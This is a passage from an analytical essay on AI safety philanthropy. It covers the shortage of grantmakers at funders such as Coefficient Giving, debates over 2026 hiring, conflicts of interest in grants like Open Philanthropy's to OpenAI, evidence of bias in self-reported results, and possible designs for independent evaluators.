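Funders employ few people to make these strategic judgements, and the money has grown much faster than the staff. In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from an organisation funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

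Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. The estimate took 20 minutes, and Hazell had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to between 70 and 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

The gap may soon widen. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock-market debut in autumn 2026, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the co-founders gave 1% of the $112 billion to AI safety in a year, funders would need about 37 more grantmakers, each moving $30 million. But the money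 may never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. If that happened, funders who had hired for a boom would have more grantmakers than they needed.

### What grantmakers do

Grantmakers judge proposals, advise the groups they fund, and create new organisations.

To judge a proposal, a grantmaker questions the applicant and talks to people who know the subject or have worked with the applicant. The grantmaker may ask for a different budget, or make later payments depend on results, before recommending the grant to a senior colleague. One call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Coefficient Giving aims for each dollar it spends on global health to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not use this multiplier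 for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and how similar grants turned out.

Grantmakers also give grantees advice and introductions. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell encouraged the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, to start a fellowship that teaches practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and grant led it to go ahead. About a third of Hazell's job was work other than making grants.

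Creating an organisation takes the most staff time per dollar. The grantmaker has to notice that something is missing, decide what a new group would do, find a founder, persuade them to leave their job and help them start. An applicant with a good proposal has already done most of this. A new group also can't spend much at first. Two grantmakers recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and already had staff and plans. Founders who apply to Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety initiatives, can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

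Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks the extra work brings benefits later because new organisations can grow and use much more money. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he warned that some teams' focus on creating organisations might keep AI giving from rising much in 2026, but it rose steeply.

### The dispute over the 2026 hiring round

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its teams working on AI and biological risks. Coefficient Giving (2026) told applicants that most of the jobs didn't require deep technical expertise and that its grantmakers were each responsible for over $10 million a year on average.

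In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, announced that Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline from 17 to 24 May because too few people had applied. He expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned to, and that each missing grantmaker usually left those millions unspent for another year.

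Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted this. Alexander named five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to investigate for a month or two and recommend millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

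Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants money from other funders, which is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's minimum return.
- Coefficient Giving funded it recently and can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue for someone to investigate.

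The last two reasons support Alexander as much as Muehlhauser, since a few part-time recommenders could shorten the queue. Outsiders can't check the claim about the minimum return, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a figure for AI safety. Larks, whose annual reviews of AI safety charities ended in 2021, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

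Muehlhauser's better reply was that the new staff would mostly do different work. He expected his team to spend most of the time it gained on strategy and creating organisations, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as far as he knew, almost always responds to applications. Alexander has since begun surveying people on how much they value about 80 AI safety accomplishments, hoping to model and perhaps one day automate parts of grantmaking.

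Abramovitch, the Manifund grantmaker who scored the YouTube channels, doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. He estimated that 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that about 50 made grants, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant to a familiar group should be quick.

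A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who would work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch answered that this group could include almost everyone alive. He also argued that if funders have plenty of money and too few projects, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

The ratio can't settle the dispute, because the right number of grantmakers depends on how many good projects are waiting. Aaron Scher, another commenter, set out four situations:

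| | Lots of money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Existing grantmakers can approve more, though extra staff would help them avoid harmful projects | Grantmakers are important for choosing, but funders may not need many |
| **Few strong applicants** | More grantmakers help only if they can create good projects | Grantmakers should run projects or raise money |

Scher thought that funders had lots of money but few strong applicants, so the case for hiring depended on whether grantmakers could create good organisations. Scher suspected that this was very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in their ability to do it.

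Funders' staff have given different accounts of how many projects are worth funding. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had limited giving, but also that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

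The growth of Coefficient Giving's technical team suggests that good applicants appear when a funder looks for them. In early 2025 the team published a detailed call for proposals, which helped it make over 200 grants that year. According to Coefficient Giving, these totaled $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year. Giving per person therefore rose only slightly, as you would expect if staff time had been limiting its grants. The totals do not show whether the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones.

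Applicants had a different complaint. One wrote that organisations keep announcing shortages, urge people who doubt their suitability to apply, and then reject nearly everyone. In June another commenter posted a rejection email from the spring round, in which Coefficient Giving reported receiving more than 1,500 applications. If it hired ten people, it hired fewer than one in 100 applicants.

An organization can receive many applications and still be short of good candidates. But the figure of 1,500 seems at odds with an appeal based on too few applications, and outsiders can't tell from it how many came close to being hired. Coefficient Giving could help by publishing how many people passed each stage, how many got offers and how many declined.

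### Four possible causes

People who can do the job may be rare. A grantmaker needs to know the field, judge people and plans, and explain a recommendation clearly to someone with less time. There are few places to learn this, because grantmakers write most of their reasoning in private documents. Coefficient Giving wrote in its rejection email that successful applicants had shown previous involvement in the field, suggested good projects to fund and reasoned well about uncertainty in a short assignment. The unfilled jobs suggest that few people meet these sensible criteria, but they can't show whether the standard is right, because the employer both sets it and decides who meets it.

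Experienced managers may be scarcer than new recruits. Hazell said that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting bright young applicants, but struggled to find people with perhaps six or more years of experience who could set strategy and build teams. Muehlhauser agreed that his team could take on only so many early-career staff before it needed more managers. Funders are also slow to give new people authority, because a bad grant recommendation is harder to catch quickly than a mistake in a research paper, which a manager can check before anyone relies on it.

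Growth rates partly support this explanation. By Hazell's rough count, Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year, while the funder's spending on technical safety, security and field-building doubled in 2025 alone. But Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, so fast growth is possible, at least for small teams. Hazell also thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

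Funders may be choosing from too narrow a group. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies who quickly went on to direct a lot of money. A commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a small sample, but Green-Lowe's census, which found no one with experience at a mainstream foundation, also suggests that the group is narrow. A governance grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, who had also started young, defended hiring inexperienced people, saying that those who share the funder's aims usually do better than experienced outsiders.

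Funders could test whether they are missing good people. Peter Slattery, a commenter who had discussed the shortage with Coefficient Giving's staff, proposed letting more people make small grants and giving bigger budgets to those who did well. If applicants who were narrowly rejected picked small projects about as well as existing staff, the hiring standard is probably too strict. The test would take time, and small grants are easier to judge than a new organisation's strategy.

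AI companies also recruit the same people. Berger wrote that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies and thought those jobs would do about as much good. Coefficient Giving does not plan to match that pay, but was considering ways to make its own more competitive. It also lost three of its longest-serving AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, to other employers in 2025. Berger has not said how many candidates turn down its offers to take company jobs, so it is unclear how much of the shortage better pay would fix.

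These causes call for different remedies. Raising salaries would do little if managers are the limit, and hiring more managers would do little if funders reject good applicants. Most of the public evidence comes from a few people at Coefficient Giving, who were often writing to attract applicants. Coefficient Giving does seem to believe the shortage is real, since it has kept hiring. It later advertised for grantmakers on a new US AI policy team (*Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*) and for recruiters to help find founders.

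### Where an independent evaluator would find staff

An independent evaluator would need some of the same people. Hiring five experienced grantmakers would take between 8% and 17% of the total, based on Hazell's figure of 30 to 60, and the evaluator would compete with both funders and AI companies for them. Outside reviewers who work in their spare time also have little time. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that there had been no time that season to update a regular guide to nonprofits. Chen and Abramovitch had about a quarter of a full-time job between them for the YouTube study.

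Someone choosing between the two kinds of work could compare them roughly. Suppose a new grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise wait a year. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a fifth, as the Center for AI Safety's discount rate implies, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of $6 million in grants. If the money would otherwise never be spent in time to help, the grantmaker adds the full $30 million, assuming the extra grants are as good as the average.

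| Grants the evaluator influences | Improvement needed to match $6 million | Improvement needed to match $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.6% | 3% |
| $50 million | 12% | 60% |

An evaluator that Coefficient Giving listened to could easily do more good than another grantmaker. An evaluator that reached only small donors would probably do less good, unless it found that some of their grants were close to worthless.

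The evaluator might also be able to hire people whom funders turn down. Funders are cautious partly because a grantmaker controls money and a manager may miss a bad decision. An evaluator's staff would publish their reasoning, and readers could challenge it before anyone acted on it, so hiring less experienced people would be less risky. Much of the work, such as tracing what former fellows did next, requires training in research methods more than AI strategy. The evaluator would still need a few experienced strategists, whom funders find hardest to hire, to choose the questions and weigh the answers.

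### Faster decisions and the records they leave

One commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standards for investigating grants instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that funders seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. In September Coefficient Giving announced that it had shortened its investigations and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

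Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety research institute 12 days after first speaking with him. Its grants are also getting bigger, and its largest for AI safety so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Even with these changes, it named staff time as the main limit on its work.

Deciding quickly can make a grant more valuable. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient Giving's money. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thought the grant would probably not have happened if the funder had been slower.

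But shorter investigations are likely to leave less to check later. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI includes published opinions that people can still compare with later events. A grant that two people approve in under two weeks will rarely leave such a record. If the grant fails, a later evaluator may be unable to tell whether the grantmaker misjudged the plan, the people or the odds.

The size of the grants makes this worse. About two-thirds of the money Coefficient Giving will have committed to this work between 2024 and the end of 2026 will date from 2026. One $160 million grant also gives an evaluator only one outcome to learn from, whereas many smaller grants would have produced a range of successes and failures.

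Coefficient Giving can keep some of this evidence without slowing down, because its staff used to write most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Tsimerman's institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by that September, and anyone can check later whether it met those targets. Before approving the money, the grantmaker could also have written down what the mathematicians should achieve by 2028 and what result would be a reason to stop funding them.

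## Independence and conflicts of interest

Written targets help only if someone scores them honestly, and staff at Coefficient Giving have usually scored their own forecasts. Donors would have more reason to trust a verdict from someone independent. Independence has at least five parts:

- Money: the evaluator's income does not depend on the verdict.
- Employment: the evaluator has not worked for the organisation and does not hope to.
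- Friendship: the evaluator is not close to the people whose work is in question.
- Beliefs: the evaluator did not start out with the organisation's assumptions about which risks matter and what would reduce them.
- Access: the evaluator can get the necessary information without relying on the organisation's goodwill.

An evaluator can have some of these and lack others. A newspaper reporter may have the first four but get no answers from the organization being evaluated. A former employee who knows the organization well may be hoping to be rehired there.

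The groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities are often independent in some ways but not others. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which calls for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines who runs these groups and reports that the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed Longview's AI programme and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. The forum has a written standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. On Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard also lets the forum's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop an evaluator from softening a report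 in the hope of being invited back.

Shared beliefs are harder to spot than financial conflicts because there is no payment or contract to disclose. Campos and Schiff describe a funding community that grew out of a few overlapping movements and one shared blog, LessWrong, and that critics have called a "near-monoculture". Its members have long-standing ties to AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. A reviewer from this community may grade a project's progress carefully without asking whether the project was a good idea. An outsider's beliefs can also bias a verdict. Bak-Coleman refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity, and a reviewer who dismisses the risk in this way would probably mark down any existential-risk project, however well its staff carried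 it out.

### How honest people overstate their own results

Suppose a fellowship has run three cohorts of 40 people. A year later, 20, 12 and 16 of them have full-time jobs in AI safety, or 40% overall. Among similar applicants whom the fellowship rejected, 30% have such jobs, so the fellowship's effect is about 10 percentage points.

The programme's staff now write their annual report. They also count part-time work and further study, since both help the field, which raises the cohorts' numbers to 30, 20 and 25. They leave out the second cohort, an online pilot. They have no data on rejected applicants, so they compare the fellows with themselves before the programme, when 5% worked in the field. They report a rise from 5% to 69%, or 64 percentage points. Every figure is true, and the staff could defend each choice.

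Researchers have measured the effect of such choices in medicine and education, where makers and outsiders often test the same kinds of product.

| Field | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medical devices | Company-sponsored studies against others | Favourable results 27% more often |
| Drugs and medical devices | Company-sponsored studies against others | Favourable conclusions 34% more often |
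| School programmes | Studies by the developer against independent studies of the same programme | Effects 1.7 times as large |
| School programmes | Tests written by the experimenters against independent tests | Effects about twice as large |

The medical figures come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to favour a product (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%), so if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured it, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on studies' conclusions as low.

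Sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the standard checks for bias, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies. A donor who judged a sponsored study by a checklist of good methods would miss the bias.

Companies might pay for studies of their most promising drugs. The research on schools deals with this objection better because it includes programmes that both the developer and an outsider tested. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* covers a 2019 draft that compared 73 developer studies with 96 independent ones, all from a US government archive of well-run studies. Effects were 70% larger in the developer studies, and 80% larger among the 18 programmes with studies of both kinds. *Effect Sizes Larger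 in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) summarises the final version, which found that developer studies showed effects 1.7 times as large for the same programme, after adjusting for differences between the studies.

Wolf suspects that a developer is more likely to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder who expects a report even when the results disappoint. Developers also choose flattering comparisons. In one reading study, the researchers dropped struggling pupils who had not finished the programme but kept such pupils in the comparison group. Developers also write their own tests, which may cover material that only their pupils have learned. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises an analysis of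 645 studies in which effects were about twice as large on experimenters' own tests, in published studies compared with unpublished ones, and in small studies compared with large ones. These differences may overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

Dividing every self-reported result in AI safety by 1.7 would probably be too generous to the organisations. The school developers had comparison groups and test scores, whereas none of the 17 AI safety training programmes audited in 2026 had published any comparison. The Center for AI Safety's research-year models also relied on estimates from people who ran such programmes. However, nonprofits have no product to sell, and some publish unwelcome findings. A cautious donor would treat a self-reported result as an upper limit and ask what the organisation had left out.

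### Recommenders who know the applicants

In a small field, the people who judge applications often know the applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund several times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he says he spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". One of the quickest heuristics is whether the evaluator knows and respects the applicant.

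This can disadvantage strangers even when recommenders do not want to favour their friends. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two applicants both appear to have a quality of 2. One is a friend the recommender has worked with for years, so the error in the recommender's impression has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The other is a stranger known only from a short form, so the error has a standard deviation of 2. Under the adjustment Karnofsky proposed for cost-effectiveness estimates, the friend scores 1.6 and the stranger 0.4. If the cut-off is 1, only the friend gets money. A friend who seemed weak would score lower than a stranger who seemed equally weak, because the recommender can be surer of the friend's weakness.

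Payment can also give evaluators an incentive to recommend grants. Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that opened in 2026, pays each evaluator 2% of the money that donors distribute on that evaluator's advice. Its first round was to involve about $20 million (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*), so fees would total about $400,000. The fee is the same whichever applicant wins, so evaluators gain nothing by favouring one over another. But an evaluator who persuades donors to wait because nothing in a round deserves funding earns nothing. Donors can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, which gives them some chance to notice an evaluator who recommends too much funding.

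### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. The grant was eight times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the funder proposed a partnership when OpenAI asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A board seat would let Karnofsky argue for safety research and policy planning within OpenAI, and would teach the funder about the field.

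The page also lists personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

These relationships bear directly on the argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fit its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Their advice was sound, since OpenAI did become one of the leading AI companies, and as insiders they may have seen this earlier than anyone else could. But a donor reading the page in 2017 could not tell how much of their confidence came from knowledge rather than loyalty.

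Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter said it was hard to establish what difference any board member makes, and was unsure what could legally be made public. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money sooner, but was virtually certain to have started anyway.

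Another commenter replied that the money could still have sped up OpenAI's research, and compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough by about 10 percentage points for a lab that can afford 100 draws, but by about 1 point for a lab that can afford 300. OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion, so the effect of the extra money depends on how much of that they would have paid.

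If the grant did speed up OpenAI, its value depends on whether OpenAI has made the world safer. Karnofsky later acknowledged in an interview, quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that some people think it has done more harm than good. Karnofsky knows more than almost anyone about what the board seat achieved, but he is a poor choice to judge it. He has since married Daniela Amodei, now president of Anthropic, and has said he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her.

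Readers know about the 2017 relationships only because Open Philanthropy published them. According to a commenter on the EA Forum, it stopped publishing such relationships by default that August and now records them internally. The commenter also said that staff with a conflict do not have to withdraw from the decision.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own part of an AI company. Coefficient Giving mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz, who invested in an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged $112 billion, but their pledges are not legally binding.

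Several people on the EA Forum worry about how donations from Anthropic's staff will affect the field. One commenter expected the staff to assume that researchers can make superintelligent AI safe within a few years, and that building more capable models helps them do it. Their money would then go to technical research, with almost nothing for groups that want to halt AI development. The article's writer agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work and still thought such research worth funding, but wanted other donors to shift towards lobbying and advocacy, which large foundations find harder to support.

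Donors could have a financial reason to avoid some projects even if they planned to keep none of the money. Suppose a $1 million campaign for an audit law would lower Anthropic's share price by 0.1%. The co-founders' pledges would then shrink by $112 million. A donor who thinks that money would do a great deal of good elsewhere could sincerely count the loss as a cost of the campaign. Selling the shares would remove this reason, but the donor would still hold the beliefs that made working at Anthropic seem right.

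The OpenAI Foundation can't easily separate itself from the company. Most of its value, roughly $130 billion, is a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A 1% fall in the value of that stake would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, about 32 times its recent $40.5 million round of grants. The head of another foundation called that round "embarrassingly small", and some philanthropy leaders say the early giving does little to settle questions about the foundation's independence.

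An evaluator paid by any of these donors would share some of their conflicts of interest. The most sensitive question in the field is whether safety research at AI companies reduces the danger or speeds it up, and the donors who could most easily pay for an answer have a stake in what it is.

### A hard case: Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

Giving What We Can is the only organisation known to have evaluated AI safety funders from outside, but it had close ties to one of the funds it evaluated. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) discloses this conflict of interest near the top. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and asked Longview to choose its grants. It also wrote the fund's public reports until partway through the evaluation, when it handed that job to Longview. Giving What We Can and the fund were both projects of the same legal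 entity, Effective Ventures.

The evaluators spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, or one working week for two people, including planning and correspondence. Dewey alone had spent longer than that trying to understand MIRI's research in 2016. Neither evaluator had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Longview showed them nearly all of its reasoning for some grants but only a summary for others, with sensitive details removed. They saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then turned down.

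The evaluators were impressed by what they saw. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two highly qualified advisers, planned a follow-up and made later funding depend on first-year results. The evaluators looked for missing considerations or bad inferences and found none, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. For an older grant, they could check Longview's forecasts against public information, and the grantee had met or exceeded those forecasts.

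Through private access, the evaluators also learned that the public record was misleading. In almost every case where they could see Longview's reasoning, Longview had considered the arguments against the grant. The fund's public reports left those arguments out, which Townsend attributes largely to Giving What We Can, the reports' author. A neutral outsider with only the public reports might have concluded that Longview never thought about downsides.

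Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either the fund or the Long-Term Future Fund over the other. The Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes, but Townsend did not think this made its grants less cost-effective. Giving What We Can recommended both and split the money in its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them.

A donor can learn little from this tie, because ten researcher-days and partial access would probably not have been enough to show that one fund was twice as cost-effective as the other. Both funds also had to meet a lower standard than a global health charity would. When Giving What We Can has no trusted evaluator to compare with, it asks only whether an evaluator's choices are plausibly among the best available. One forum user had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund was comparable to GiveWell, partly because Giving What We Can recommended them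 together. Someone who had worked on the evaluations replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good by their own worldview, which may not mean giving to the most thoroughly vetted option.

Giving What We Can planned a new evaluation of both funds in 2025, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, three years after the first. Longview's grantmaking team has more than doubled since the first evaluation, so the people and methods that Townsend examined may have changed considerably.

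### What distance costs

The evaluators who knew most about AI safety organisations also had the closest ties to them.

| Evaluation | Ties | What the evaluator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research on AI Safety Camp | The camp paid for it, and two directors had attended | Participants' careers and survey answers |
| Giving What We Can on Longview's fund | It started the fund and shared a legal entity | Some internal reasoning |
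| Open Philanthropy on its OpenAI grant | Its head had housemates and a fiancée's brother at OpenAI | Board meetings |

Nottingham, working mostly from public information, could not rank the six research groups. Some information is private for good reasons. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support confidential or unusually risky projects. Funders could show such material to an outside evaluator in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator's summary.

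Disclosure is the easiest remedy and was the main one in the OpenAI and Longview cases. Readers learn from it that a verdict may be biased, but not by how much. In education, readers can at least use the factor of 1.7 as a starting point. But education studies often lack even basic disclosure, and Wolf had to write to researchers to find out who had paid for some of them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN's panel of forty experts named its funders, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence that funders control the panel. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that in September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest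 after a newspaper investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Recusal, where a person with a conflict leaves the decision to others, works well when a funder has many qualified people, but AI safety has few. In the example of the two applicants, removing the recommender who knows one of them would leave both scoring 0.4, and the panel would reject two good projects instead of one. Recusal also fails when the person with the conflict is in charge. If Karnofsky had withdrawn from the OpenAI decision, his own employees would have had to judge a partnership built around his seat on the board. Finally, recusal can't correct for beliefs that the whole field shares.

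Paying outside reviewers helps if the terms protect them. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the same client has much the same incentive as a staff member, and the client may not publish an unfavorable report. The funder could instead pay a fixed fee in advance and promise to publish whatever the reviewer finds. Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which evaluators publish their measures and methods before they see results. This would have prevented the imaginary fellowship from dropping its second cohort. Preregistration would not help with questions of strategy, where reviewers disagree about what counts as success. For those, a funder could hire two reviewers with opposing views of AI risk and publish both verdicts.

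Publishing an analysis can reduce evaluators' need for private access. In 2025 Giving What We Can evaluated the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. The evaluators took the institute's published 2022 model of the Against Malaria Foundation and applied assumptions from the institute's later work. The foundation then looked about as good as the institute's top-recommended charity, though the estimate was very uncertain. Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet. The institute agreed that its analyses were inconsistent and said it would revisit them, but argued that the evidence on malaria and wellbeing was too weak to settle the comparison.

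An outsider could do this because the institute had written down its assumptions and used a common unit. Longview had no set measure of a grant's benefit and no minimum standard for funding one. It told Townsend that maintaining such a measure and standard would take time away from finding and assessing grants, and Townsend accepted that this might be right for a funder that makes few grants.

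## Forms an outside evaluation could take

Unlike Longview, an outside evaluator makes no grants, so it can offer donors only a verdict and the reasons for it. It needs a model that links a project's results to the risk of catastrophe, people with the strategy expertise to judge that model, independence from the groups under review, and published reasoning that others can correct. No existing evaluator has all four, but people have built or proposed evaluators that have some of them.

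| Design | Model linking results to risk | Expertise | Independence | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst's reviews | Informal | One person's | Tends to fade as the analyst becomes known | Yes, while the reviews last |
| Panel that values each further dollar | Each member's own, mostly unstated | High | Low, since many members lead groups in the field | Partial |
| Open database with named reviewers | Informal | Depends on who reviews | Mixed, but readers can see the ties | Yes |
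| Machine forecasts of results | None | Needed to choose the questions | High towards grantees | Yes |
| Estimates for each worldview | Explicit | Needed for every worldview | Depends on who makes the estimates | Yes |

### One analyst's reviews

Larks's yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which ended in 2021, compared charities mainly by the research they had produced. This method suits groups that publish papers but works less well for a fellowship or a lobbying group, whose main effects don't appear in the literature.

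Zvi Mowshowitz's lists cover a wider range. The 2025 edition drew on two years of applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and added some groups that had not applied. Readers can sort an online version by mission, funding needed or confidence. Mowshowitz puts the groups he is surest of in bold, but recommends them only to donors whose goals and model of the world match the group's, which leaves the strategic judgement to the donor. He also removes any organisation that asks, so a donor can't tell whether he thought a missing group was weak, never looked at it or removed it at its own request.

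Instead of a 2026 edition, Zvi gave donors some top picks and discussed Lightcone Commons, where he is a paid evaluator. The same post included a fundraising letter for Balsa Research, a policy group he founded. He disclosed both ties. But his case suggests that lone analysts rarely stay outsiders because those who write good reviews are invited to help give the money away.

### A panel that values each further dollar

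The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method it calls the S-process. Thezvi and the Survival and Flourishing Fund describe its main steps:

1. Each panel member draws a curve for each organisation, showing how much the member values the next dollar at every level of funding.
2. Software simulates the members taking turns, each giving to the organisation whose next dollar that member values most.
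3. The members vote on what to discuss, argue about their differences and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the members, which settle how much money follows each one's advice, and can adjust the final grants.

Suppose Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a group of auditors and a fellowship.

| | Auditors, first $100,000 | Auditors, second $100,000 | Fellowship, first $100,000 |
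|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 | 4 |

If they acted separately, both would fund the auditors, who would get $200,000, and the fellowship would get nothing. In the simulation, Ana goes first and gives the auditors $100,000. Ben now values a further gift to the auditors at 1 and a gift to the fellowship at 4, so he funds the fellowship. If they took turns giving $1,000, they would share the cost of both grants, but the totals would be the same.

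Ana's 10 and Ben's 9 need not mean the same thing, because the software compares each member's numbers only with that member's other numbers. This avoids the problem that stopped Sempere, the lack of a common unit. But the process never produces an estimate of how much good the auditors do, so a donor who trusts neither Ana nor Ben learns little from the result.

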